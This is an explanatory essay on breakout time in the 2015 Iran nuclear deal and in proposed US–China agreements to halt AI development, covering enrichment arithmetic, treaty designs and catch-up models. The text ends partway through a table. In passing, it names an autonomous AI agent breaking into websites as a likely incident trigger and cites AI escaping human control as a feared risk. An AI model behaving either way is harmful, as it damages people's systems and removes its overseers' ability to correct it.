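# Breakout time and the capability gap in agreements to halt AI development

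## What breakout time means and why an AI halt would need it

Breakout time is how long a state that decides to abandon an agreement would need to reach what the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators built the 2015 deal with Iran around it. Some advocates of an agreement to stop developing more powerful AI have since borrowed the term, because such an agreement raises the same worry that one side may start again in secret and the other may find out too late.

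Suppose two states agree to a halt, meaning that from a certain day both stop training AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Later, State B's government decides to cheat. It moves AI chips into a building that inspectors do not know about and begins training there. State A has a limited number of months to notice, confirm the violation, and respond. The table follows one such case, with invented numbers.

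| Month | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B decides to cheat and moves its first chips the same day | All clocks start |
| 2 | Frontier training is running again in B | Resumption time: 2 months |
| 5 | A has evidence that it accepts | Detection delay: 5 months |
| 8 | A's response takes effect | Implementation delay: 3 months |
| 12 | Without a response, B would reach the finish line | Breakout time: 12 months |

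Resumption time ends when B is training at the frontier again, at the level of the most capable systems of the day. Breakout time continues until an endpoint the estimator chooses, such as when B's new system matches A's best. The detection delay ends when A's government accepts the evidence, which may be long after its intelligence service first became suspicious. The implementation delay exists because sanctions, sabotage or a restart of A's own training all take time to have an effect.

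Subtracting the implementation delay from the breakout time gives the response window, here 12 − 3 = 9 months. A violation that A discovers within nine months is one it can still stop. In the table A finds out in month 5, with four months to spare. Now cut the breakout time to seven months and leave everything else alone. The response window falls to four months, and the same evidence in month 5 comes a month too late, although A's inspectors worked just as fast as before. For the response to arrive in time, detection delay plus implementation delay must come to less than the breakout time. (If B plans for months before it does anything forbidden, A has nothing to detect in those months, and they too come out of the window.)

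Negotiators can partly choose the breakout time. The essay *AI breakout time*, on the web forum LessWrong, proposes stopping AI development early enough that a rogue actor would still need a long time to reach dangerous capabilities, so the other parties could catch it well before then. On this view, a halt can work with imperfect inspection as long as cheating is slow.

### What a violator needs

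A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. During the run, software adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the run. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Frontier runs need so many of these operations that developers use thousands of specialised AI chips, housed in data centers that need a lot of electricity and cooling.

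Two other routes save computation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computation originally used. Algorithmic progress improves training methods so that the same ability takes fewer operations to produce. A hidden data center that is too small to matter in the first year of a halt might therefore matter by the tenth.

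### Two proposals for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide from May 2026, also lists a ban above 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. These caps are well below the frontier, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep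 using existing AI applications, but nobody could train a new model on that scale.

States would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit supports the FLOP limit by making training on small, unmonitored clusters slow. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a training run, which is a reasonable assumption, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 would need about a month. A violator who wanted to train quickly would therefore have to hide far more than 16 chips. Better algorithms would weaken this protection, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

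Under the enforcement articles, a state has five days to respond to an inquiry about its conduct, and the parties can request inspections at short notice. Responses to a violation range from sanctions to, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military operations against the facility. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. This gives the parties generous warning of an open withdrawal, but they have to estimate how much warning they would have of a secret one.

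The second proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a year-by-year scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, a team of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, the decision to seek a deal falls to a US president in 2028 or 2029.

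The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to get ready. In the early 2030s both countries train more capable systems under a shared ceiling, which they raise in step. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and put those systems to work on AI safety. Development towards superintelligence resumes around 2040, if by then the AI systems reliably do what people intend. Only the pause that begins in the mid-2030s is strictly a halt, but breakout is possible earlier, because a state could secretly train above the shared ceiling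 at any time after the deal begins.

The two groups differ most over how long the arrangement must hold. MIRI's team has decades in mind. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a complete and permanent pause, which the scenario's team labels Plan S, on the grounds that it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades and that the risk of a covert project succeeding would grow the longer it lasted. The disagreement is milder than this suggests, since a member of the AI Futures Project, in an online exchange with critics, called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The difference in duration matters for estimating breakout time because a margin that is comfortable for five years may be gone after twenty.

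### Why the capability gap enters

When two states halt AI development on the same day, one has more capable AI systems than the other. That state is the leader, and the other is the follower. The capability gap is the difference in ability between their best systems. The raw lead measures this gap in time, as the number of months since the leader's best systems were as capable as the follower's are now.

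While the leader keeps to the halt, its capability stays fixed, and a follower that cheats has to close the capability gap to catch up. The time this takes, called the catch-up time, is the breakout time measured to the leader's level. A wide gap gives the leader's inspectors longer to find the follower's hidden site, while a narrow gap may leave even highly competent inspectors too little time. If the leader cheats, its breakout time has to be measured to some other threshold, because it is already at its own level. The same halt can therefore give one party a long warning and the other a short one.

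The raw lead is a poor estimate of the catch-up time because it reflects how fast the leader worked with large data centers it didn't need to hide. A secret project has fewer chips and must conceal its staff and electricity use, which slows it down. But the follower can catch up faster by learning from the leader's publications and people, distilling its models or stealing its weights. This kind of progress is diffusion, while own research is what a state does with its own chips and researchers and no help from the leader's work. Stealing the weights could close the whole gap in the time it takes to copy a file. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo holds that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If he is right, a halted leader gives the follower less and less new work to copy, though everything it published before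 the halt remains available.

Two estimates from the literature on AI halts differ widely because they describe different scenarios. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might reach the American level in around six months, with China working openly, using all its chips and breaking no agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's estimate that a state hiding 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and then a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. Both figures are judgements or model outputs, and nobody has observed either event. The longer estimate is also less firm than it looks because, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, many on the team had different intuitions about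 covert projects, and they remain substantially uncertain.

The gap also affects whether countries reach an agreement at all. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Plan A argues that a follower has a reason to sign, since an enforced tie is better than losing the race. The leader would give up its advantage in such a tie, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

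### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI but have not agreed to a halt. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides first discussed AI formally in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not signal an agreement about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

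Before the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. A government may want to report such an accident but would want to conceal a secret training run, so the channel would do little to shorten the detection delay, though it would give a suspicious government a place to raise questions.

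Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns the use of AI and does not limit training.

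MIRI's suggested path to a treaty gives a rough sense of how much remains to be done. Its second stage includes secure channels between senior officials, regular disclosure of each side's AI hardware, and advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations on verifiable training limits come after that. The United States and China have announced a channel, but neither of the other two measures.

The United States is not currently moving toward a halt. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the country opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week, and Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Xi has called for international cooperation on AI and promoted open-source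 models, but he has not proposed stopping development in doing so. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as their unfinished business.

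## How breakout time was calculated for the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators of this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), defined breakout time narrowly, as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration explains that analysts watch the production of weapons-grade uranium closely because it determines the pace of the whole project.

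Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. To raise that share, Iran spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in thousands of centrifuges, which split it into one stream with more U-235 and another with less. Uranium for power plant fuel contains 3 to 5% U-235, and uranium for a weapon contains about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country that enriches uranium for electricity already has the equipment to make bomb material.

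### Working out the year

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. One unit is a fixed amount of effort, and the number a job requires depends on how much uranium goes through the machines and how far they enrich it. The standard formula first assigns a value to uranium in which the share of U-235 is x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is then the value of everything that comes out of the centrifuges, less the value of what went in:

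work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

Here P, W and F are the weights of the product, the waste and the feed in kilograms. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% U-235 left in the waste, takes about 218 kg of feed and 193 SWU. A bomb's worth of 25 kg therefore takes about 4,800 SWU. Under the deal, Iran could enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. If each machine delivers 0.9 SWU a year, all of them together deliver about 4,550, and the time needed is

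4,800 ÷ 4,550 ≈ 1.05 years,

or a little under 13 months.

Published calculations use somewhat different inputs. Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a smaller bomb, with 16 kg of uranium in the finished core and another 4 kg lost in processing. Enriching that much uranium takes about 4,000 SWU. The paper also assumes a lower output per centrifuge of 0.79 SWU a year, an average taken from Iran's production figures, and arrives at a breakout time of 12 months. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that a bomb would take 27 kg of uranium and 5,000 SWU. He put the IR-1's output at between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU, the 5,060 machines would again need 12 months.

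The agreement between these results is partly luck. Combining Heinonen's larger bomb with the Wisconsin Project's weaker centrifuges gives 15 months, and the opposite combination gives nine and a half. "One year" is a round number from the middle of that range. The standard amount of uranium for one bomb is also ambiguous. The IAEA defines it as 25 kg of U-235, which at 90% enrichment means nearly 28 kg of uranium, but many analysts use 25 kg as the total weight of uranium.

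Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time, because 60 to 70% of the work for a bomb lies between natural uranium and about 4% enrichment, as former US negotiator Richard Nephew wrote for Brookings (2015). A state can shorten the time further by using its uranium less efficiently. The Wisconsin Project calculated the effect if Iran began with 3.5% uranium and discarded waste that still contained 1% U-235, a higher share than in natural uranium. The work would fall from 4,000 SWU to 955, and 5,060 centrifuges would finish in 2.9 months. Iran would need 1,053 kg of the enriched gas to do this.

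### What the deal changed

John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, promised to lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to at least a year, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The table combines Defense One's figures for the earlier programme with the limits listed in two Arms Control Association publications, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) and *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

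| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000, of several types | 6,104 IR-1s | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 9,000 to 10,000 | 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |

The Wisconsin Project's figures show how the limits on centrifuges and uranium stock worked together. With the roughly 9,000 centrifuges it was running in October 2015 and its existing stock as feed, Iran would have needed 1.6 months to produce enough material for a bomb. Without the stock, it would have needed 6.8 months. Cutting the centrifuges to 5,060 but keeping the stock would have raised the breakout time to only 2.9 months. Doing both would have raised it to 12 months. Defense One compares the inputs to sliders, since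 negotiators can let one rise as long as they push another down.

The 12-month figure assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium, although the deal let it keep 300 kg of enriched gas, a little over a quarter of what a bomb requires. Using that gas would have saved some time. In a similar case, Heinonen estimated that 500 kg would shorten a nine-month breakout to between seven and eight months. The cap on the enrichment level also mattered because, according to the Arms Control Association, reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90%.

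Inspections shorten the detection delay and let the other parties check the inputs to the calculation, but they are not part of the calculation itself. Inspectors had daily access to Iran's enrichment and storage sites and could ask to visit places where they suspected undeclared work. The deal also restricted plutonium, the other material for a bomb, by requiring Iran to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak. Nephew expected the plutonium route to take Iran many years.

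### Why US officials asked for a year

According to Defense One, the US negotiators had instructions to secure a one-year breakout time for at least a decade. *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traced the figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said the administration would settle for a year's notice, which he thought would leave "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October 2014, Kerry was presenting a year as the official standard. In February 2015, the British Foreign Secretary called it the negotiators' "key red line".

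The one-year standard was meant to leave enough time to detect a violation, impose new sanctions, and attack if the sanctions failed. Chin and Lincy doubted that sanctions could work so quickly. They cited Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist, who argued that if Iran's leaders felt compelled to break the agreement openly, no financial pressure would change their minds. If he was right, the standard depended on the threat of force, although Kerry had not mentioned force when he explained it.

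Heinonen estimated how much of the year the detection delay would use up. He expected inspectors to detect open cheating within about two weeks, after which the IAEA's board would need another week or two to respond. If Iran tried to conceal the work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of sampling and argument at least another month. He estimated that the breakout itself would take seven to eight months, which would leave other governments only three or four months to act. Derasat's critique, *The Iran Time Bomb*, added that US intelligence agencies might take months to confirm the evidence before presenting a case for action to the president.

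No public document derives the one-year figure from such a timetable. Samore did not think breakout made sense as a basis for the talks, but he called it "a political fact of life", as quoted in Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). A State Department official later described it as a useful way to put numbers on negotiating goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Congress and the public could also discuss it without classified information. The choice of a year was therefore a political judgement, though a technical calculation tied it to a number of centrifuges.

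### The inspectors' older deadlines

Between 1988 and 1995, long before the Iran deal, the IAEA developed criteria for how often inspectors should check different materials, based on each material's conversion time. This is the time a state would need to turn the material into the finished metal components of a bomb. The table compares the conversion times in the IAEA's current glossary with the detection goals in an earlier edition.

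| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains the principle that detection should take about as long as conversion. In practice the goals are loose enough that a state with highly enriched uranium metal could finish shaping it in ten days, while inspectors who met their one-month goal might find out weeks later. However, the conversion times are pessimistic because they are based on a state that has already built and tested every other part of the bomb and has all its processing plants ready.

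The goals also leave out the implementation delay. The JCPOA's negotiators tried to allow for it by slowing the state down as well.

### What happened to the estimate after 2018

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. From July 2019, the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted. The estimates below come from the Arms Control Association, the Congressional Research Service, and Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, which used a computer model of Iran's centrifuges.

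| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Director of National Intelligence, in Arms Control Association |
| Late February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service |
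| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency, in Congressional Research Service |

Breakout time fell to one week because Iran could start from more highly enriched uranium. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. By the formula above, making 25 kg of 90% uranium from 60% uranium takes about 56 SWU if the waste keeps 20% U-235, compared with 4,800 SWU from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could do this work in five days, although Iran would need extra time to rearrange them.

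Iran could have diluted or exported this uranium and dismantled its newer centrifuges, but it would have kept what it had learned from running them. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a full return to the deal would therefore have left Iran with a breakout time of less than a year. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* identified 60% enrichment and experience with advanced centrifuges as the two developments most likely to make a one-year breakout time unattainable.

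In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a truce in April. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which relied on unnamed sources, US intelligence analysts estimated before June 2025 that Iran could produce a complete weapon in three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and by May 2026 the second war had not changed it. These estimates include the time to build the bomb as well as to make the uranium, so they don't mean that breakout time rose from a week to a year.

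Nobody outside Iran can now repeat the calculation with verified inputs. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The highly enriched uranium is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* notes that inspectors are supposed to check it every month. They have been unable to do so for well over a year. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

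The deal collapsed because the United States left it and Iran then stopped complying, so its collapse is not evidence that the calculation was wrong. The estimate stayed at about a year while Iran kept to the limits and fell when Iran added centrifuges and enriched uranium, as the formula implies. These events don't show whether a year's warning would have been enough, because Iran told the IAEA about its breaches in advance and made no known rush to build a bomb. From March 2022 to June 2025 the estimate was a week or less, yet US intelligence still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. A short breakout time is evidence of a state's capability, and the Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 against treating it as evidence of intent.

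### Objections to the measure

Critics object that breakout time covers only enriching enough uranium for a bomb and leaves out the work of building one. This made little practical difference when the deal was concluded, because US intelligence thought the weapon work would take a year and that Iran could do it while enriching the uranium. Both would therefore be ready after about a year. The omission became seriously misleading when breakout time fell to a week, because a bomb was still expected to take much longer. In 2022 a State Department official put the weapon work at about a year, and in 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, put it at several months.

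One practical reason to measure only the time needed to produce the uranium is that inspectors have their best chance of catching a violation during enrichment, when they can count centrifuges and weigh uranium. A state can make the other components in small laboratories while it enriches, and this work is hard to detect, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. Nephew conceded in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that timing a single bomb is an oversimplification. A state with one crude weapon invites attack without being able to retaliate. A government that wanted several bombs before it revealed its intentions would need more uranium, and so more time.

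The inputs are also disputed. The figure of 0.79 SWU per centrifuge is an average inferred from production, and the Wisconsin Project warned that Iran might have run its machines below capacity or run more of them when inspectors were away. Nephew thought Iran was unlikely to have deliberately held its machines back, because it had wanted to build up a large stock quickly, and he considered 1 SWU a reasonable assumption. The estimates for newer centrifuges were less certain because those machines had no comparable public record.

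Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, criticized the official estimate for assuming that a cheating Iran would use only the 5,060 permitted centrifuges and leave about 14,000 spare ones in storage. Nephew agreed that Iran would want to use the spares, but replied that installing them would take a long time. At its fastest, Iran had installed about 5,000 machines in one year and 6,000 in the next, and inspectors could hardly have missed a project of that size. This is a good answer as long as the inspectors remain in the country.

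The amount of uranium assumed for a bomb affects the breakout estimate just as much. Some experts believe a moderately skilled designer could build a bomb with 7 kg. Using that amount instead of 16 kg cuts the Wisconsin Project's estimate from 12 months to about five. Nephew replied that a government risking war for its first bomb would want to be sure it worked, and would not economise on uranium.

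A further objection was that the limits would expire. Nephew expected the breakout time to stay at a year until 2025 and to shorten after 2030, when the cap on Iran's stock of enriched uranium ended. Obama told NPR in 2015 that after 13 to 15 years, advanced centrifuges might reduce it "almost down to zero" (quoted in Endtime's *State Dep't Clarifies Obama's 'Muddled' Words on Iran Nuclear Breakout Time*). He defended the deal on the grounds that it gave more than a decade of assurance. That is a fair defence if governments use the decade to change what Iran's leaders want, as the Arms Control Association recommended. The deal collapsed years before January 2026, when the first of the relevant limits was due to expire.

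The most serious objection is that the one-year figure applied only to sites that Iran had declared. Analysts distinguish breakout at declared sites from sneakout, in which a state makes its bomb material at a secret site. (A state that trains AI in a hidden data center is attempting a sneakout.) According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government considered sneakout the more likely route for Iran. The International Crisis Group pointed out that nearly every country that sought the bomb in the previous three decades had worked in secret, and that Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow were secret until Western intelligence exposed them. It argued that a fixation on breakout drew attention away from inspections, the main protection against sneakout.

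Defenders of the measure replied that a secret route would be much slower because Iran would have to start without its declared machines and material. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in 2013 that the United States would almost certainly detect one. Heinonen was less confident, recalling that the Soviet centrifuge programme had escaped detection for years and that North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant had come as a surprise.

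Heinonen also described a mixed route, in which Iran would produce low-enriched uranium at a known plant and take it to a smaller secret one. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, about 1,200 IR-1s could turn 3.5% uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material within a year, while starting from natural uranium would take about 5,060. The 300 kg limit made a sneakout harder too, because Iran could not openly keep enough low-enriched uranium to make one bomb. Nephew gave a similar reason for storing the spare centrifuges instead of destroying them. If Iran did not need to make replacements, any sign of centrifuge production would look suspicious.

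These protections depended on knowing what Iran had and where it was. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Iran first told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the June 2025 war. Inspectors have never visited it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

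## Choosing the start and finish lines for an AI breakout estimate

The Iran estimates ran from a known stock of uranium and centrifuges to one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material. An AI estimate has no standard start or finish. The violator might start from its own best model, one that anyone can download, or one it has stolen. The estimate might end when the violator breaks the training limit, matches the other side, or builds something dangerous.

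The halt modelled in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has breakout times ranging from days to about 48 months, depending on the start and finish lines chosen. Gan's capability scale runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader halts at 0, with the follower six months behind. If the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds, it catches up with the leader after 12 months. Extending Gan's equations, the follower would reach 1 after about 48 months, while a leader that cheated would get there in 18. Either state could break a training limit of 10^24 FLOP within days. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the model has the violator working at full speed with all its chips, which a secret project could not do.

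### Where the clock starts

The estimate depends on what a government already has on the day it decides to cheat. A trained model gives it a head start, much as partly enriched uranium would have given Iran one. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these had published weights, which nobody can take back, so any violator can start from a model at least as good as the best published one. This is why the draft treaty caps further training of existing models at a tenth of the limit for new ones.

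The estimate also depends on chips. Gan's follower keeps all its computing power, which doubles every six months, and its secret programme is already running when the clock starts. The resumption time would be added to the 12 months, and a smaller hidden stock of chips would lengthen the estimate further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists as an open question how long actors with different starting capabilities would take to make their own chips, build a data center, or reach a given level of AI.

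### Four possible finish lines

Inspectors and lawyers would prefer to time the crossing of the training limit, because the limit is a number. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict what a system can do, but they restrict computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft counts any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove intent.

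However, a violator has achieved little by crossing this line. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times the computation the proposed limit allows. With 10,000 H100s, a violator would reach the limit in about three days, so its breakout time would be barely longer than its resumption time.

Developers can also do more within the same limit as they improve their data and algorithms, so Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI development to continue even under a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If their proposed ban on research failed to slow this trend, a training run at the limit three years into the halt could achieve as much as a run 27 times as large could have at the start.

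Finke used a related finish line to choose a notice period for leaving an agreement. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a run at the limit but still has to build the data center. The fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, while MIRI's draft requires twelve.

The leader's government would care more about when the follower catches up. It can define that target by testing its own systems, but the time needed is harder to estimate because it depends on how the follower makes progress. With the same six-month lead, Gan's variations give catch-up times from 4.4 to 12 months. This finish line can't be used to time a leader that cheats.

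Catching up with the leader may not be decisive either. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower cheats throughout a 36-month halt and overtakes the leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. In that case, being overtaken is a serious loss only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, which Gan has to assume. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence has less reason to estimate when the follower will catch up, since catching up gives the follower only abilities that the leader already had.

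Defence ministries would want to know when a violator's lead becomes decisive, for instance because it could undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. This finish line works when the violator is already the leader, and also when two states are at the same level and the violator moves ahead on the first day. But nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. For two equal states, Gan tries values from 0 to 18 months of full-speed progress, and the breakout time at the start of the halt equals the value chosen.

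A stated danger level, such as fully automated AI research, matters to every country, including those with no AI industry. It also applies whichever party cheats. Scher and colleagues define breakout by such a level, as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because progress might become very fast after that point.

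Nobody can say at what point AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Governments would also have to agree on what they fear. Finke, discussing when to lift a halt, notes that governments and their expert advisers might disagree over how to weigh mass unemployment against AI that escapes human control. Finke also observes that conditions that track the real risk are generally harder to verify. The same is true of finish lines. The training limit is exact but only loosely related to danger, so it is best used to establish that someone has cheated. A danger level is a better guide to how low the limit should be.

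### The September 2026 proposal

The LessWrong essay on AI breakout time, which appeared shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, applies the design of the Iran deal to an AI pause. Other proposals would freeze AI at its present level, ban dangerous capabilities, or cap chips and training runs. The essay proposes starting with the time a skilled team with ample resources would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one, and setting the permitted level low enough that this would take at least two to three years. "Dangerous" covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, and the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

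The target is longer than Iran's one year because AI progress is harder to predict. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least a year, so that slow institutions have time to react, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. That allows for an estimate three times too long. With the same error, the target's lower end of two years would give only eight months, so it is too low. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary and notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. As with Iran, the figure does not come from a timetable for detection and response.

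The author thinks AI is only one to two years away from full recursive self-improvement at the current pace. If so, a halt at today's level would fall short of the target breakout time. Governments could lengthen it by allowing fewer chips or less capable models. The essay suggests that halting with OpenAI's GPT-6 and a limit of N chips might give about the same breakout time as halting with an earlier model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and a limit of 2N. The author's instinct is to go below the present level by destroying the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6.

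The permitted level would also change during the halt. Suppose Model 8 is the most capable model allowed, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority in charge might withdraw Model 8 and make Model 7 the new ceiling. If someone published the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority could not undo the release, so it would lower the chip limit instead.

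Rival governments would have to agree to such changes quickly. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the training limits at once if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, and a government that stood to lose its best model would have reason to refuse.

### Is 80% of the way too close?

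The essay's case for a low ceiling depends on progress speeding up near the finish, because better AI helps researchers build the next system. Getting from 80% to 100% of the way to danger would then take less time than getting from 60% to 80%. Gan similarly assumes that research at the top of the scale runs ten times as fast as at the bottom on the same chips. The table uses Gan's equation to calculate how long a leader working at full speed would take to cross each fifth of the scale.

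| Part of the scale | Months, with computing power doubling every six months | Months, with computing power fixed at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 9.7 | 13.0 |
| 20 to 40% | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 40 to 60% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 60 to 80% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
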